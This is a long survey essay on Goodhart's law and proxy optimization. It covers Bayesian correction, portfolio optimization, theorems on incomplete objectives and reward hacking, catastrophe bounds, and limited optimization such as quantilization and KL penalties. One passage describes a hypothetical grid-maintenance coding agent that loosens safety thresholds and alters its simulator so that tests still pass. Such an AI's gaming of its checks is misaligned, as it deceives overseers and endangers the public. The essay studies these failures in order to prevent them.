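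Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, once believed that Bayesian reasoning prevents at least regressional Goodhart failure, the kind that comes from noise. He withdrew this claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a reply to Armstrong. He asks why it would be safe to optimize a weighted average of several roughly right utility functions if it is dangerous to optimize one of them, since the average is itself only roughly right. The average may withstand more optimization pressure before it fails, but Demski sees no reason to think it would withstand an unlimited amount.

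According to a Bayesian's own prior, the Bayesian's estimates are calibrated, meaning free of predictable error. If the prior is wrong, the estimates can be consistently too high, and may stay too high even as evidence comes in. Demski therefore thinks that a method that learns from its record of errors handles regressional failure better than Bayesian updating alone. Someone who has often seen an estimate turn out too high should stop accepting it. He adds that such a record doesn't help much with extreme values that have rarely come up.

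Bayesian learning has good guarantees if one of the hypotheses it considers is true, an assumption known as *realizability*. Without it, learning can go wrong indefinitely. Suppose a forecaster is sure that a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, when in fact it is fair. She becomes nearly certain of 70% whenever heads are a few tosses ahead, and nearly certain of 30% whenever tails are. The lead keeps changing, so she never settles on either. When she forecasts about 70%, heads still come up only half the time. Demski thinks real agents usually lack a true hypothesis, because an agent is a small part of the world and cannot hold a complete description of it.

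Even realizability may not be enough. Suppose the true utility function is on the list with a weight of 0.4, all the functions run from 0 to 1, and the others can all be fully satisfied together, but only if the true one scores 0. Satisfying the others scores 0.6 and satisfying the true function scores 0.4, so the agent chooses the option that is worst by the true utility. Demski concludes that, without further assumptions, only a weight above one half guarantees the true function any consideration. At a weight of 0.6, for example, the chosen option must score at least a third on the true function, provided some option satisfies it fully. He admits that this worst case is pessimistic, since functions that seem plausible to people will usually agree on a lot.

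Armstrong replied that the last argument works only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If people lose a great deal when something they value almost disappears, the agent has a strong reason to preserve some of it. Suppose the agent divides one stock of resources between the true utility, with a weight of 0.4, and another function, with a weight of 0.6. If both are linear, the weighted average is highest when the other function gets everything. If each equals the square root of its share, the average is highest when the true utility gets about 31% of the resources, which gives it about 55% of its maximum value.

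He also accepted that his approach needs realizability, and proposed to guarantee it by defining the target as whatever a specified procedure constructs from a person's preferences. A large enough set of hypotheses would then be bound to contain it. Demski was inclined to look for methods that don't need the assumption, partly because he doubted that people have an exact utility function. He was also reluctant to assume anything about resources. He thought it might be more useful to rely on the fact that all the serious candidates generalize from the same evidence. That should make it hard to satisfy some while completely failing others, but he wasn't sure it would be enough.

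Armstrong's claim is true if "properly accounting for all our uncertainty" means having the right prior, but then it nearly restates the problem. His square-root reply is more useful because it is an assumption about value that people can argue for or against. It still doesn't deal with other agents who exploit the proxy. Demski thinks that requires some randomness in the choice, as in quantilization (choosing at random among the better options).

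### Priors that nobody can check

Christian Smith, who spent about two and a half years as a research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, objects on more practical grounds. He argues that the Bayesian correction needs a prior, and that the data to support one don't exist in many of the cases where charities most need it. He thinks it is a mistake to express every kind of uncertainty as a precise probability, because made-up numbers then get the same treatment as numbers with good evidence behind them.

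Smith's main example is giving deworming drugs to whole populations in places where nearly all infections are light and come from two species, whipworm and roundworm. Light infections rarely cause obvious symptoms. The case for treating them is extrapolated from a study in a place with much heavier infections and additional kinds of worm, with a series of discounts for the differences. Smith doesn't think even careful people can make such an extrapolation reliably. He suggests that someone sceptical of such models might survey experts instead, and would probably fund a different health programme.

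Options X and Y illustrate why the objection is serious. X wins if the prior has a standard deviation of 2 (a variance of 4), but Y wins if the standard deviation is above about 2.8 (a variance of 7.8). Few people could say confidently which figure better describes the spread of value among charities, let alone among charities of a new kind.

Defenders of the Bayesian approach replied that doing without a prior doesn't avoid the difficulty. Someone who ranks options by their raw estimates chooses as if the prior variance were infinite, which is harder to believe than a variance of 4 or 7.8. The curse also affects more than expected values. A person who prefers whichever option looks good under the most models tends to overestimate how many models really favour it. Bayesians also don't have to treat all probabilities alike, since they can give up a poorly supported one after much less evidence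 than a well-supported one.

GiveWell said it had looked for a way to adjust its models for the optimizer's curse but hadn't found a promising one. Instead, it gives little weight to small differences in estimated cost-effectiveness. For deworming, it also asked a senior adviser to assess the evidence independently and paid for research that might prove its conclusions wrong. These measures resemble what Smith recommends, and a Bayesian could recommend them too. The remaining disagreement is about what to do when the investigation ends and the prior is still a guess. In that case it seems sensible to try several plausible priors and see whether the choice changes. If it does, as with X and Y, a single corrected figure would hide the most important fact about the decision, which is that it depends on the prior.

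### Optimized portfolios against equal weights

Finance offers an unusually good test of this view, because investors have long records of returns and a precise theory of how to use them. In Harry Markowitz's theory, published in 1952, an investor estimates each asset's average return and how the returns vary together, then calculates the portfolio with the best balance of return and risk. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared fourteen versions of this method with dividing money equally among the assets. None of the fourteen consistently beat the equal split across seven datasets, even though several used Bayesian shrinkage or other corrections for estimation error.

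An earlier version of the study, *1/N* (2006), explains how optimization magnifies small errors. Suppose two assets each have an average return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio puts half the money in each. If the investor instead estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the portfolio calculated by the formula has 635% of her money in that asset, financed by a 535% short position in the other. In one dataset of American industries, the recommended holdings ranged from about −3.8 million percent to nearly a million percent.

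For the main comparison, DeMiguel and colleagues estimated the inputs from 120 months of data, recorded the resulting portfolio's return in the next month, then moved forward a month and repeated the process. They measured performance partly by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. For a set of American stock-market sectors, the optimal portfolio chosen with hindsight had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38. The portfolio optimized using only past data had a ratio of 0.08, and the equally weighted portfolio had a ratio of 0.19.

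The standard Bayesian correction, called Bayes–Stein, shrinks each asset's estimated return towards a common value. Portfolios built with it had lower Sharpe ratios than equally weighted ones in every reported dataset except one with only three assets, where the difference could easily have been due to chance. The correction moved the estimates between 31% and 66% of the way to the common value across datasets, and DeMiguel and colleagues concluded that it still relied too heavily on past average returns. Methods that didn't use those averages and didn't allow bets against assets did much better. Ruling out such bets is also a kind of shrinkage, because it has the same effect as raising the estimated returns of the assets one would otherwise bet against.

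They also calculated how much data an investor would need. If the variances and correlations are known and only the average returns have to be estimated, the uncorrected optimal portfolio beats equal weights on average only when the number of months of data, M, satisfies

M > N / (S*² − S₁²)

where S* is the true Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio and S₁ is that of the equal-weight one. More assets mean more averages to estimate, and the closer equal weights come to the best portfolio, the less there is to gain. With monthly Sharpe ratios of 0.15 and 0.12, typical of the American stock market, the formula gives about 3,090 months for 25 assets and 6,170 for 50, or roughly 250 and 500 years. Having to estimate the correlations too makes the wait longer. In simulations, methods designed to deal with estimation error shortened it only moderately.

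Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023 and found the same overall pattern, although more methods now beat equal weights in some datasets. In their results, shrinkage improves monthly Sharpe ratios after trading costs, but often not by enough to beat equal weights.

| Assets | Number | Equal weights | Optimized, uncorrected | Optimized, Bayes–Stein |
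|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors and market | 11 | 0.219 | 0.140 | 0.160 |
| US industries and market | 11 | 0.221 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
| National stock indexes and world index | 9 | 0.092 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| Market, size and value portfolios | 3 | 0.152 | 0.124 | 0.135 |
| Portfolios sorted by size and value, and market | 21 | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.293 |
| The same with three more factor portfolios | 24 | 0.194 | 0.422 | 0.458 |

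Shrinkage improved the optimized portfolio in all six datasets, but it never changed whether that portfolio beat equal weights. The portfolio did so in one dataset, both with and without the correction. Even there, Bayes–Stein did worse than equal weights when measured by the certainty-equivalent return, which is the risk-free return that an investor would accept in place of the portfolio.

Estimates can still improve on dividing money equally. DeMiguel and colleagues said they used equal weights as a benchmark, not a recommendation. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, confirmed the figures of 3,000 and 6,000 months theoretically and explained why equal weights are so hard to beat. If a single factor drives all returns and the remaining risks can be diversified away, the equal-weight portfolio approaches the best possible one as the number of assets grows.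 But when there are few assets relative to the months of data, they found that mixing equal weights with an estimated portfolio does better than equal weights alone. *Horses for Courses*, by Platanakis, Sutcliffe and Ye, found that optimization with Bayes–Stein shrinkage and no bets against assets beats equal weights for dividing money among broad asset classes but loses to them for choosing individual stocks.

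The strongest challenge comes from *Lest we forget*, in which Barroso and Saxena (2019) did roughly what Demski recommends and learned the correction from past forecasting errors. They checked how well each kind of input had predicted its own later values across the whole history of American stocks. Past variances were a fairly good guide to future ones, and correlations moved part of the way back towards the average. Past average returns were negatively related to later returns, so the usual method had been favouring the wrong stocks. Barroso and Saxena shrank each kind of input according to its own record and then applied Markowitz's formula unchanged.

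In 1,000 comparisons on randomly drawn large stocks, the resulting portfolios outperformed other methods more often than chance would explain. The correction also largely removed the disappointment. For the 50 largest stocks, the uncorrected method forecast a level of loss that should have been exceeded in 1% of months, but actual losses exceeded it in almost half of months. With the correction, this happened in 0.83% of months. The correction drew on a large archive, including many stocks that no longer trade. A charity assessing its first programme of a new kind has no such archive, so it can't use this method to find out how far to shrink its estimates.

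## The view that an incomplete objective eventually fails

Correcting an estimate for noise makes it more accurate, but it can't add something the objective leaves out. A school that measures test scores perfectly still learns nothing about its pupils' curiosity. If it chooses between an hour of drill and an hour of free reading based on scores alone, it will choose drill every time. People who hold the third view think such an omission is worse than an ordinary error, because a maximizer keeps sacrificing the missing thing as long as doing so raises the score at all.

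### What maximizing does to a missing feature

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this idea in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters, such as the amount of happiness or beauty. The target utility u rises with every feature. The proxy û depends on only some features and rises with each of those. The rest are the *unmentioned* features. Each feature k has a lowest possible value, b_k. Resources are scarce, so each state s has a cost c(s), which rises with every feature, and a state is feasible only if its cost is within the budget. The functions u, û and c are continuous.

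An optimizer changes the state bit by bit, always within the budget, and approaches the highest proxy score it can get. It can take any route that meets these conditions. The central theorem is that if the process settles on a state s*, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its minimum in s*.

To prove this, suppose that some feature k that the proxy omits is above its minimum in s*. Lowering k by a small amount ε reduces the state's cost without changing the proxy score, which does not depend on k. Because the cost function is continuous, we can then raise some feature j that the proxy includes by a small amount δ and keep the state feasible. The new state has a higher proxy score than s*, so s* did not have the highest score among feasible states.

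The proof never uses the target utility, so it also covers a proxy that measures something else entirely. For instance, people may care about x but maximize y because the two usually go together. Neth thinks this explains why such correlations disappear under optimization pressure. Once the optimizer has spent the whole budget, it can raise y further only by spending less on x.

The theorem alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the result "may not even be suboptimal". In one of Neth's examples, the budget allows x + y to be at most 5, the target is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. A unit of either feature uses the same amount of the budget, but a unit of y adds twice as much to the target, so someone who knew the target would also put everything into y. An argument against proxies needs the further premise that losing the features the proxy omits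 is bad.

### Happiness and beauty

Neth's main example has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The target utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone, perhaps because nobody can measure beauty. Neither feature can fall below zero, and the budget is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

so each further unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a target utility of 6.64. Maximizing the proxy instead leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, for a target utility of 4.25.

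Whether this counts as harm depends on the starting point. Maximizing the proxy lowers the target utility from 6 to 4.25 when starting from (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 when starting from (2, 2).

Target utility can rise before it falls, which a comparison of the end points does not show. An optimizer that starts at (3, 3) and first uses the rest of its budget to increase happiness reaches (3.58, 3), where the target utility is 6.58, almost the highest possible. After that, each further gain in happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last. At (4, 2) the target utility is back to 6, and the last quarter of a unit of happiness requires giving up two units of beauty. An optimizer that starts at (2, 2) and does the same also reaches (4, 2), which raises the target utility from 4 to 6 before it falls to 4.25. Both routes end in overoptimization, but only the first ends with a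 lower target utility than it started with.

The same example can show how an omission differs from the errors the first view tolerates. Suppose the proxy is x + wy, where the correct value of w is 1.

| Weight on beauty | Happiness | Beauty | Target utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 | 1.60 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 2.40 |

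Halving the weight on beauty does little harm, as expected with a flat maximum, but leaving beauty out does fourteen times as much harm. If beauty could fall to −100, the first three rows would stay the same, but the target utility in the last row would drop to about −96. A decision-maker can therefore be quite wrong about how much things matter, provided that everything important gets a substantial weight. Any weight below about 0.05 leads to the same state as a weight of zero.

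### When losing a feature makes things worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell supplied the missing premise with a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. For every utility level v, the set of all states that are within the budget and have utility of at least v must be closed and bounded. The lower limits on features don't restrict this set. Roughly, if one keeps moving in any direction, the state eventually either exceeds the budget or has utility below v.

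Under this condition, maximizing any incomplete proxy pushes the target utility below any level v, provided that an unmentioned feature can fall far enough. A continuous function has a maximum on a compact set, so one of the feasible states with target utility of at least v has the highest proxy score among them. Lowering an unmentioned feature in that state frees resources to increase a mentioned one, which raises the proxy score. The feasible state with the highest proxy score overall must therefore have a target utility below v. Compactness tends to hold when features have diminishing value or take increasing resources to improve, because trades that are worthwhile at first then stop being worthwhile.

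Neth objects that Compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if some feature can fall far enough, which may not be possible. The happiness example satisfies Compactness, yet someone who starts at (2, 2) ends up better off, because beauty can't go below zero.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If no state has utility below v, then every feasible state has utility at least v, and the feasible states extend without limit toward having less of everything. But proxies can also fail when utility has a lower bound. Suppose the target utility is 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This function violates Compactness, but it ranks states exactly as x + y does, so maximizing happiness from (3, 3) still makes things worse. Neth adds that unbounded utility functions cause their own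 problems in decisions under uncertainty.

He proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest target utility has at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum. Given the theorem, maximizing the proxy then never reaches the best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Given the theorem, maximizing the proxy then eventually makes things worse than at the start. In the happiness example, Minimal Balance holds from any starting point, while Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2).

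To make Minimal Balance plausible, Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The proxy is like a deal that suits only the people in the room, whereas a good one would leave something for at least one person outside. His example of Actual Balance is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. The department may do well to write slightly less significant papers if it can publish many more, but no number of papers could make up for a total lack of significance.

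The new conditions also require less of the target utility than Compactness, which needs a full scale of value. Stretching that scale unevenly can turn a utility function that satisfies Compactness into one that doesn't, as the example with values between 0 and 1 shows. Actual Balance needs only an order of states, which may have gaps, and Minimal Balance needs only a set of best states. People who doubt that value comes in measurable amounts can therefore still accept the argument.

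But Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. If losing a certain feature would make things worse than they are now, whatever was gained in return, the theorem only needs to establish that the feature will be lost. So the argument depends on whether the condition is true in the case at hand. It is easy to believe about a department that already does good research, but harder to believe when things are going badly. For example, a famine relief programme that maximizes calories and ignores taste may reduce taste to its minimum and still be a great improvement.

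### Neth's dilemma

Neth calls the regret from maximizing the proxy *ideal proxy loss*. In the happiness example it is 2.40, so it would be worth giving up 2 units, but not 3, to find and maximize the true utility function. *Actual proxy loss* instead compares the result with the starting state. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2). If several states tie for the highest proxy score, one can calculate the loss for the worst of them.

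These losses worsen the first section's dilemma between broad and narrow utility functions. Nobody can write down a broad one, and maximizing a narrow one eventually goes wrong under the balance conditions. In decision theory, people should maximize a utility function, but the theory doesn't specify which one. Neth compares this to an objection that the philosopher Nelson Goodman made in 1946 to formal systems of inductive reasoning. How well these systems work depends on their basic predicates, which people have to choose before applying them.

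One reply is that nobody has to write down a utility function. In Savage's theory, a person whose preferences obey certain axioms already behaves as though maximizing some utility function, so obeying the axioms would be enough. Neth answers that this gives very little guidance, because the axioms put no limit on what the function values. An AI system that obeyed all of them could still kill everyone. Also asking the system to learn people's preferences brings back the original difficulty, because learning someone's preferences is about as hard as learning their utility function.

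He concludes that decision procedures that maximize some function are often self-defeating in the long run. He applies this to cost-benefit analysis and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources it has. He also uses it to explain what is bad about value capture, in which simple metrics replace a person's richer values. People can avoid this failure by stopping early or switching proxies, but then they are no longer maximizing a fixed function.

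Neth's dilemma isn't exhaustive, because a proxy can include every feature and still be crude. The one in the second row of the table has one weight wrong by half, yet loses less than 3% of the available value. Neth says that his model leaves out proxies that simplify the formula but keep all the features. His dilemma is therefore most serious when people can't measure an important feature even roughly, or don't know that it exists.

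### The long run, uncertainty and control

The theorem describes where optimization ends, and Neth admits that it implies nothing about how soon trouble starts, which depends on the route. On the route from (3, 3) described above, the target utility falls below its starting level only during the last 20% of the gain in happiness. A government that wants to raise literacy by a few points can't tell from the theorem whether it is near that stage.

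The model also leaves out uncertainty. Neth suggests reading each feature as an expected value, so that "beauty" becomes the average amount of beauty a choice would bring. All the proofs still work under this reading, but it doesn't capture how features vary together. For example, one choice might give an even chance of both happiness and beauty or neither, while another gives an even chance of only happiness or only beauty. The two choices have the same expected features, but someone who values happiness and beauty most in combination would want to tell them apart.

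A third assumption is that the optimizer can exchange any feature for any other. If it has no power over a feature, it can't reduce it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an optimizer that must leave unchanged every feature the proxy leaves out, so that any gain on a well-chosen proxy is a real gain. From (3, 3), such an optimizer would stop at (3.58, 3), with a regret of only 0.06. They doubt that anyone could reliably enforce this restriction, since it means protecting a long list of features that nobody has written down. Events outside the optimizer's control can also keep a feature from reaching its minimum, but Neth thinks relying on that would be unwise.

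The proof also assumes that lowering an unmentioned feature always frees up resources, which is often false in practice. An employer who maximizes output has a reason to keep workers healthy, even if the objective doesn't mention health, because sick workers produce less. Up to a point, lowering their health saves nothing, so the proof's step of lowering health and spending the saving fails. This protects unmentioned features only while the mentioned ones depend on them. An employer who replaces the workers with machines no longer has this reason to keep them healthy.

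### Proxies that can never mislead

A stricter requirement for a proxy is that improving on it never makes the outcome worse by the target's measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies whether a proxy can meet this requirement when agents follow a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions in each situation. A *reward function* scores what happens, and the value of a policy is the total reward it brings on average. Two reward functions are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise.

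Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 when clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It never scores one set of rooms above another that is truly better, although it sometimes scores equally good sets differently. Simplifying the values can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

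These safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. Suppose each room is worth 1 and the proxy ignores the kitchen. A policy that cleans the attic with probability 0.1, and otherwise cleans nothing, has a value of 0.1 under both the proxy and the true objective. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1. The proxy therefore ranks a small chance of a clean attic above the certainty of a clean kitchen. The squared utility in the first section failed for a similar reason, since it ranked sure outcomes correctly but misranked gambles.

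Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable (no change of policy raises one and lowers the other) only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum of how often it leads to each action in each situation. If policies are pictured as points in a space, each reward function divides that space into parallel sheets of equal value. When the two sets of sheets are tilted differently, some small step from any interior point raises one reward and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because there is still room for such a step. With a finite list of policies, there may be no such step, and a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

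This result rules out proxies that are safe for every possible comparison, but few people need that guarantee. Optimizing a hackable proxy doesn't always sacrifice true value. For example, if the kitchen is worth 3 and the proxy counts every room as 1, a robot with time to clean the whole house still does the right thing. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value counts against the proxy even if an optimizer is unlikely to find that policy. Their example is that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also report that when other researchers built faulty proxies by hand for nine settings, optimizing them led to reward hacking in five.

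In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a weaker definition. They call a proxy hackable if it correlates with the target on the behaviour of some reference policy, but maximizing it gives a lower true value than that policy does. If the reference policy is the status quo, a hackable proxy has a positive actual proxy loss.

### Competence and catastrophe

None of these results shows how large the damage will be when the worst possible outcomes are very bad. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) addresses this question for an agent that knows its environment well and maximizes a reward fixed in advance. The objective is *consequentialist*, which here means that it scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brings them about.

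They define catastrophe by means of two baselines. *Contemporary value*, V₀, is the best average result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot with an untrained network for a brain would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. *Primordial value*, V̄, is the best average result when a highly capable agent maximizes a reward function that contains no information about the designer's wishes. Such an agent might rearrange the world to match some random pattern. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and in the cases that Marklund and colleagues have in mind V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is well above it. A result is *catastrophic* if its value is below a safety threshold V† that satisfies

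V̄ + σ̄/2 ≤ V† ≤ V₀

where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. A catastrophe in this sense is worse than leaving the agent switched off, but it isn't the worst thing possible, which would take an agent that deliberately maximized the opposite of what the designer wants.

The proxy can avoid catastrophe only if it contains enough information about the true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that the number of bits must be at least

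(1/p) · D

Here D measures, in bits, how different a coin that lands heads with probability V† is from one that lands heads with probability V̄ + σ̄/2. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The other quantity, p, is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, on average over the environments it might face.

The division by p arises because the designer has to plan for contingencies. Suppose all outcomes fall at random into a million groups, and the environment will make only one group attainable. The designer writes the proxy before anyone knows which one. The agent will choose the highest-scoring outcome in that group, so the designer has to give enough information about every group to make its highest-scoring outcome likely to be safe. This takes a million times as much information as a single group would need.

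If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, and p is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the total is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger figures in practice. They have not measured this, but to illustrate the scale they suggest that specifying one possible future of a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of such futures.

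A more serious doubt is that the theorem assumes the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning how good one outcome is teaches nothing about any other. But someone who learns that people dislike one kind of blackout can infer a good deal about other kinds. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which outcomes form clusters. Outcomes in the same cluster have the same value, and the values of different clusters are independent. The bound keeps its form, but p now refers to the most attainable cluster. They argue that clustering may not help much, because similar outcomes may be about equally attainable, so that a cluster is no easier to reach than any one of its members. This is plausible for narrow clusters, but if a cluster is as broad as "the grid works and nobody gets hurt", a capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome in it, and the factor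 1/p would be close to 1. How bad the problem is therefore depends on how broadly values generalize, which the theorem doesn't settle.

In this model, the agent's competence is what leads to catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing periodic simulation tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get a single change accepted, so it could do little harm. A very capable one might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. It could reduce outages by loosening the thresholds, then modify the simulator so that the code still passed its tests. This would create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but there are too many possible failures for anyone to foresee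 them all.

If competence is the danger, limiting it should help. Marklund and colleagues model this by starting from P₀, an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, and choosing a new mixture P to maximize

λ · (expected proxy reward under P) − KL(P, P₀)

where the last term measures how far P has moved from P₀, and λ is the optimization pressure. At λ = 0, the agent stays with the harmless mixture and gets V₀. They prove a result they call *Goldilocks' Law*. However few bits the designer can send, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ give a value above V₀. The only condition is that, with some probability, the policies in the starting mixture are not all equally good in fact.

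The proof uses a very noisy proxy, equal to a small number η times the true reward, plus random noise. As λ increases from zero, the agent shifts towards policies with higher proxy scores. The noise doesn't favour bad policies over good ones on average, so the value rises at first, at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. For example, with two policies worth 0 and 1, equally likely at the start, and η = 0.1, the value initially rises by 0.025 per unit of λ.

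The gain can therefore be very small, and a designer with a particular proxy can't use the theorem to work out how large λ should be. Limiting the agent also gives up some of the good it could have done. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually train AI systems for a limited time and then deploy them without further learning. Such systems don't explicitly maximize a consequentialist objective when people use them, and the conditions under which they are safe remain an open question.

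## The view that the proxy should be optimized only so far

Goldilocks' Law doesn't specify how far to optimize a particular proxy, and people who favour limited optimization have proposed several ways to set the limit. A decision-maker can accept any option that scores well enough, choose at random among the better options, penalize unusual behaviour, or stop improving the score partway. These methods leave the proxy unchanged and are meant to keep its user within the range where it is valid.

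### Satisficing

In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word *satisficing* for a way of choosing that he thought described people better than maximizing does. The decision-maker sets an aspiration level, takes the first option that reaches it, and lowers the level if no option does after a while. Many used-car dealers set prices this way. They start in the middle of the range for comparable cars, and if a car hasn't sold after about 24 days, they cut its price by about 3%.

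Simon was mainly concerned with people who lack the information or computing power to find the best option. But satisficing also reduces optimization pressure, because the search ends sooner. Suppose the foundation from the first section sets an aspiration level of 8 and funds the first programme it finds with a proxy score at least that high. A scores 8.8, B scores 7.5 and C, the overrated long shot, scores 15. If the foundation looks at A first, it funds A, which is the best choice. If it looks at C first, it funds C, with a regret of 3. Raising the level to 9 would leave only C, and lowering it to 7 would let in B as well. Any level that admits A also admits C, because an aspiration level is a minimum and badly overrated options have high scores.

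A satisficer's safety therefore depends on the order in which it considers options. People usually think of familiar options first and stop at one of them, but a powerful search program might find a strange one first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) raises the further problem that a satisficer might build a maximizer. For example, an agent that only has to reach a certain profit could do so by creating another agent that pursues profit without limit.

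### Choosing at random from the better options

In the announced paper, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute, proposed a method called *quantilization*. It requires a distribution, D, of options that the decision-maker trusts, such as the plans competent people would come up with. A *q-quantilizer* ranks these options by proxy score and picks one at random, in proportion to D, from the top fraction q. If q is 1, it imitates D. As q approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring option that D ever produces.

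Let h(a) be the harm done by option a, which is never negative, and let H be the expected harm of choosing from D. The quantilizer chooses a with probability D(a)/q if a is in the top fraction and 0 if it isn't, so its probability Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Therefore

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ Σ D(a)h(a)/q = H/q

MIRI gives the example of an agent whose objective is to make money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash. Suppose one in a thousand of the plans that human traders propose would cause a crash, and count the harm of a crash as 1, so H is 0.001. A 0.01-quantilizer then has an expected harm of at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. The harm is that high only if all the dangerous plans score in the top 1%, where they would make up a tenth of the plans. If dangerous plans are no more likely than others to score well, the expected harm stays at 0.001. A maximizer would be certain to cause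 a crash if the highest-scoring plan were dangerous.

The proof holds no matter how bad the proxy is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely to be safe, even though nobody has inspected the apples.

A commenter on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* thinks the important part of Taylor's work is another theorem. If all one knows about the harm is a limit on its average under D, no other method does better than a quantilizer. All the harm might come from a single option, and nobody knows which, so a guarantee of H/q requires that no option become more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D. Under that restriction, a quantilizer gets the highest average proxy score because it gives the top-scoring options as much probability as possible until none is left.

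The commenter also suggests a simpler method that is almost as good, drawing N options from D and taking the one with the highest proxy score. An option can be chosen only if it is among the N draws, so it is at most N times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw from D, and the expected harm is at most N times H. The best of 100 draws has the same bound as a 0.01-quantilizer. On average, it is at about the 99.0th percentile of proxy scores, while the quantilizer's choice is at the 99.5th.

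These bounds apply to a single choice. If an agent quantilizes each day's trading separately, the increases in risk can multiply. Suppose a crash happens only if someone makes the same reckless trade three days in a row, and a human trader makes it with probability 0.01 each day, independently. The human's chance of causing a crash is one in a million. A 0.1-quantilizer might make the trade with probability 0.1 each day, which raises the chance to one in a thousand, a thousandfold increase. Quantilizing over whole three-day plans limits the increase to tenfold, but the number of possible plans grows quickly with their length.

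*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the same idea to an agent that observes false rewards in some states. The agent visits every state, then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward above some threshold and stays there. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, 100 of 10,000 states show false rewards, and at least 1,000 states have an observed reward of 0.9 or more. At most a tenth of those observed rewards are false, so the agent's expected true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it chose the state with the highest observed reward instead, its true reward could be 0. The paper's optimal threshold is 1 minus the square root of the proportion of false states, which is 0.9 in this example. The method assumes that it is safe to visit every state once.

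### Penalties for departing from a reference policy

A quantilizer puts a hard cap on how much more likely an option can become. A softer method subtracts from the proxy score a penalty that grows as behaviour departs from a reference policy. Developers of language models do this when they train a model on a proxy for human preferences. They usually penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of how many times more likely the model is than the reference policy to produce the model's outputs. This penalty can fail if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.

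In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan recommend another measure of departure, the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ (μ(x) − μ₀(x))² / μ₀(x)

Here x is a situation together with the action taken in it, μ₀(x) is how often x occurs under the reference policy, and μ(x) is how often it occurs under the new one. If x becomes 1,000 times as likely, it contributes to the KL divergence in proportion to the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 7, but to the chi-squared divergence in proportion to roughly 1,000. The chi-squared penalty therefore discourages very unusual behaviour much more strongly.

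Suppose the target and the proxy have a positive correlation r under the reference policy. Measure the gain in each, relative to that policy, in standard deviations under it. Laidlaw and his colleagues prove that

target gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

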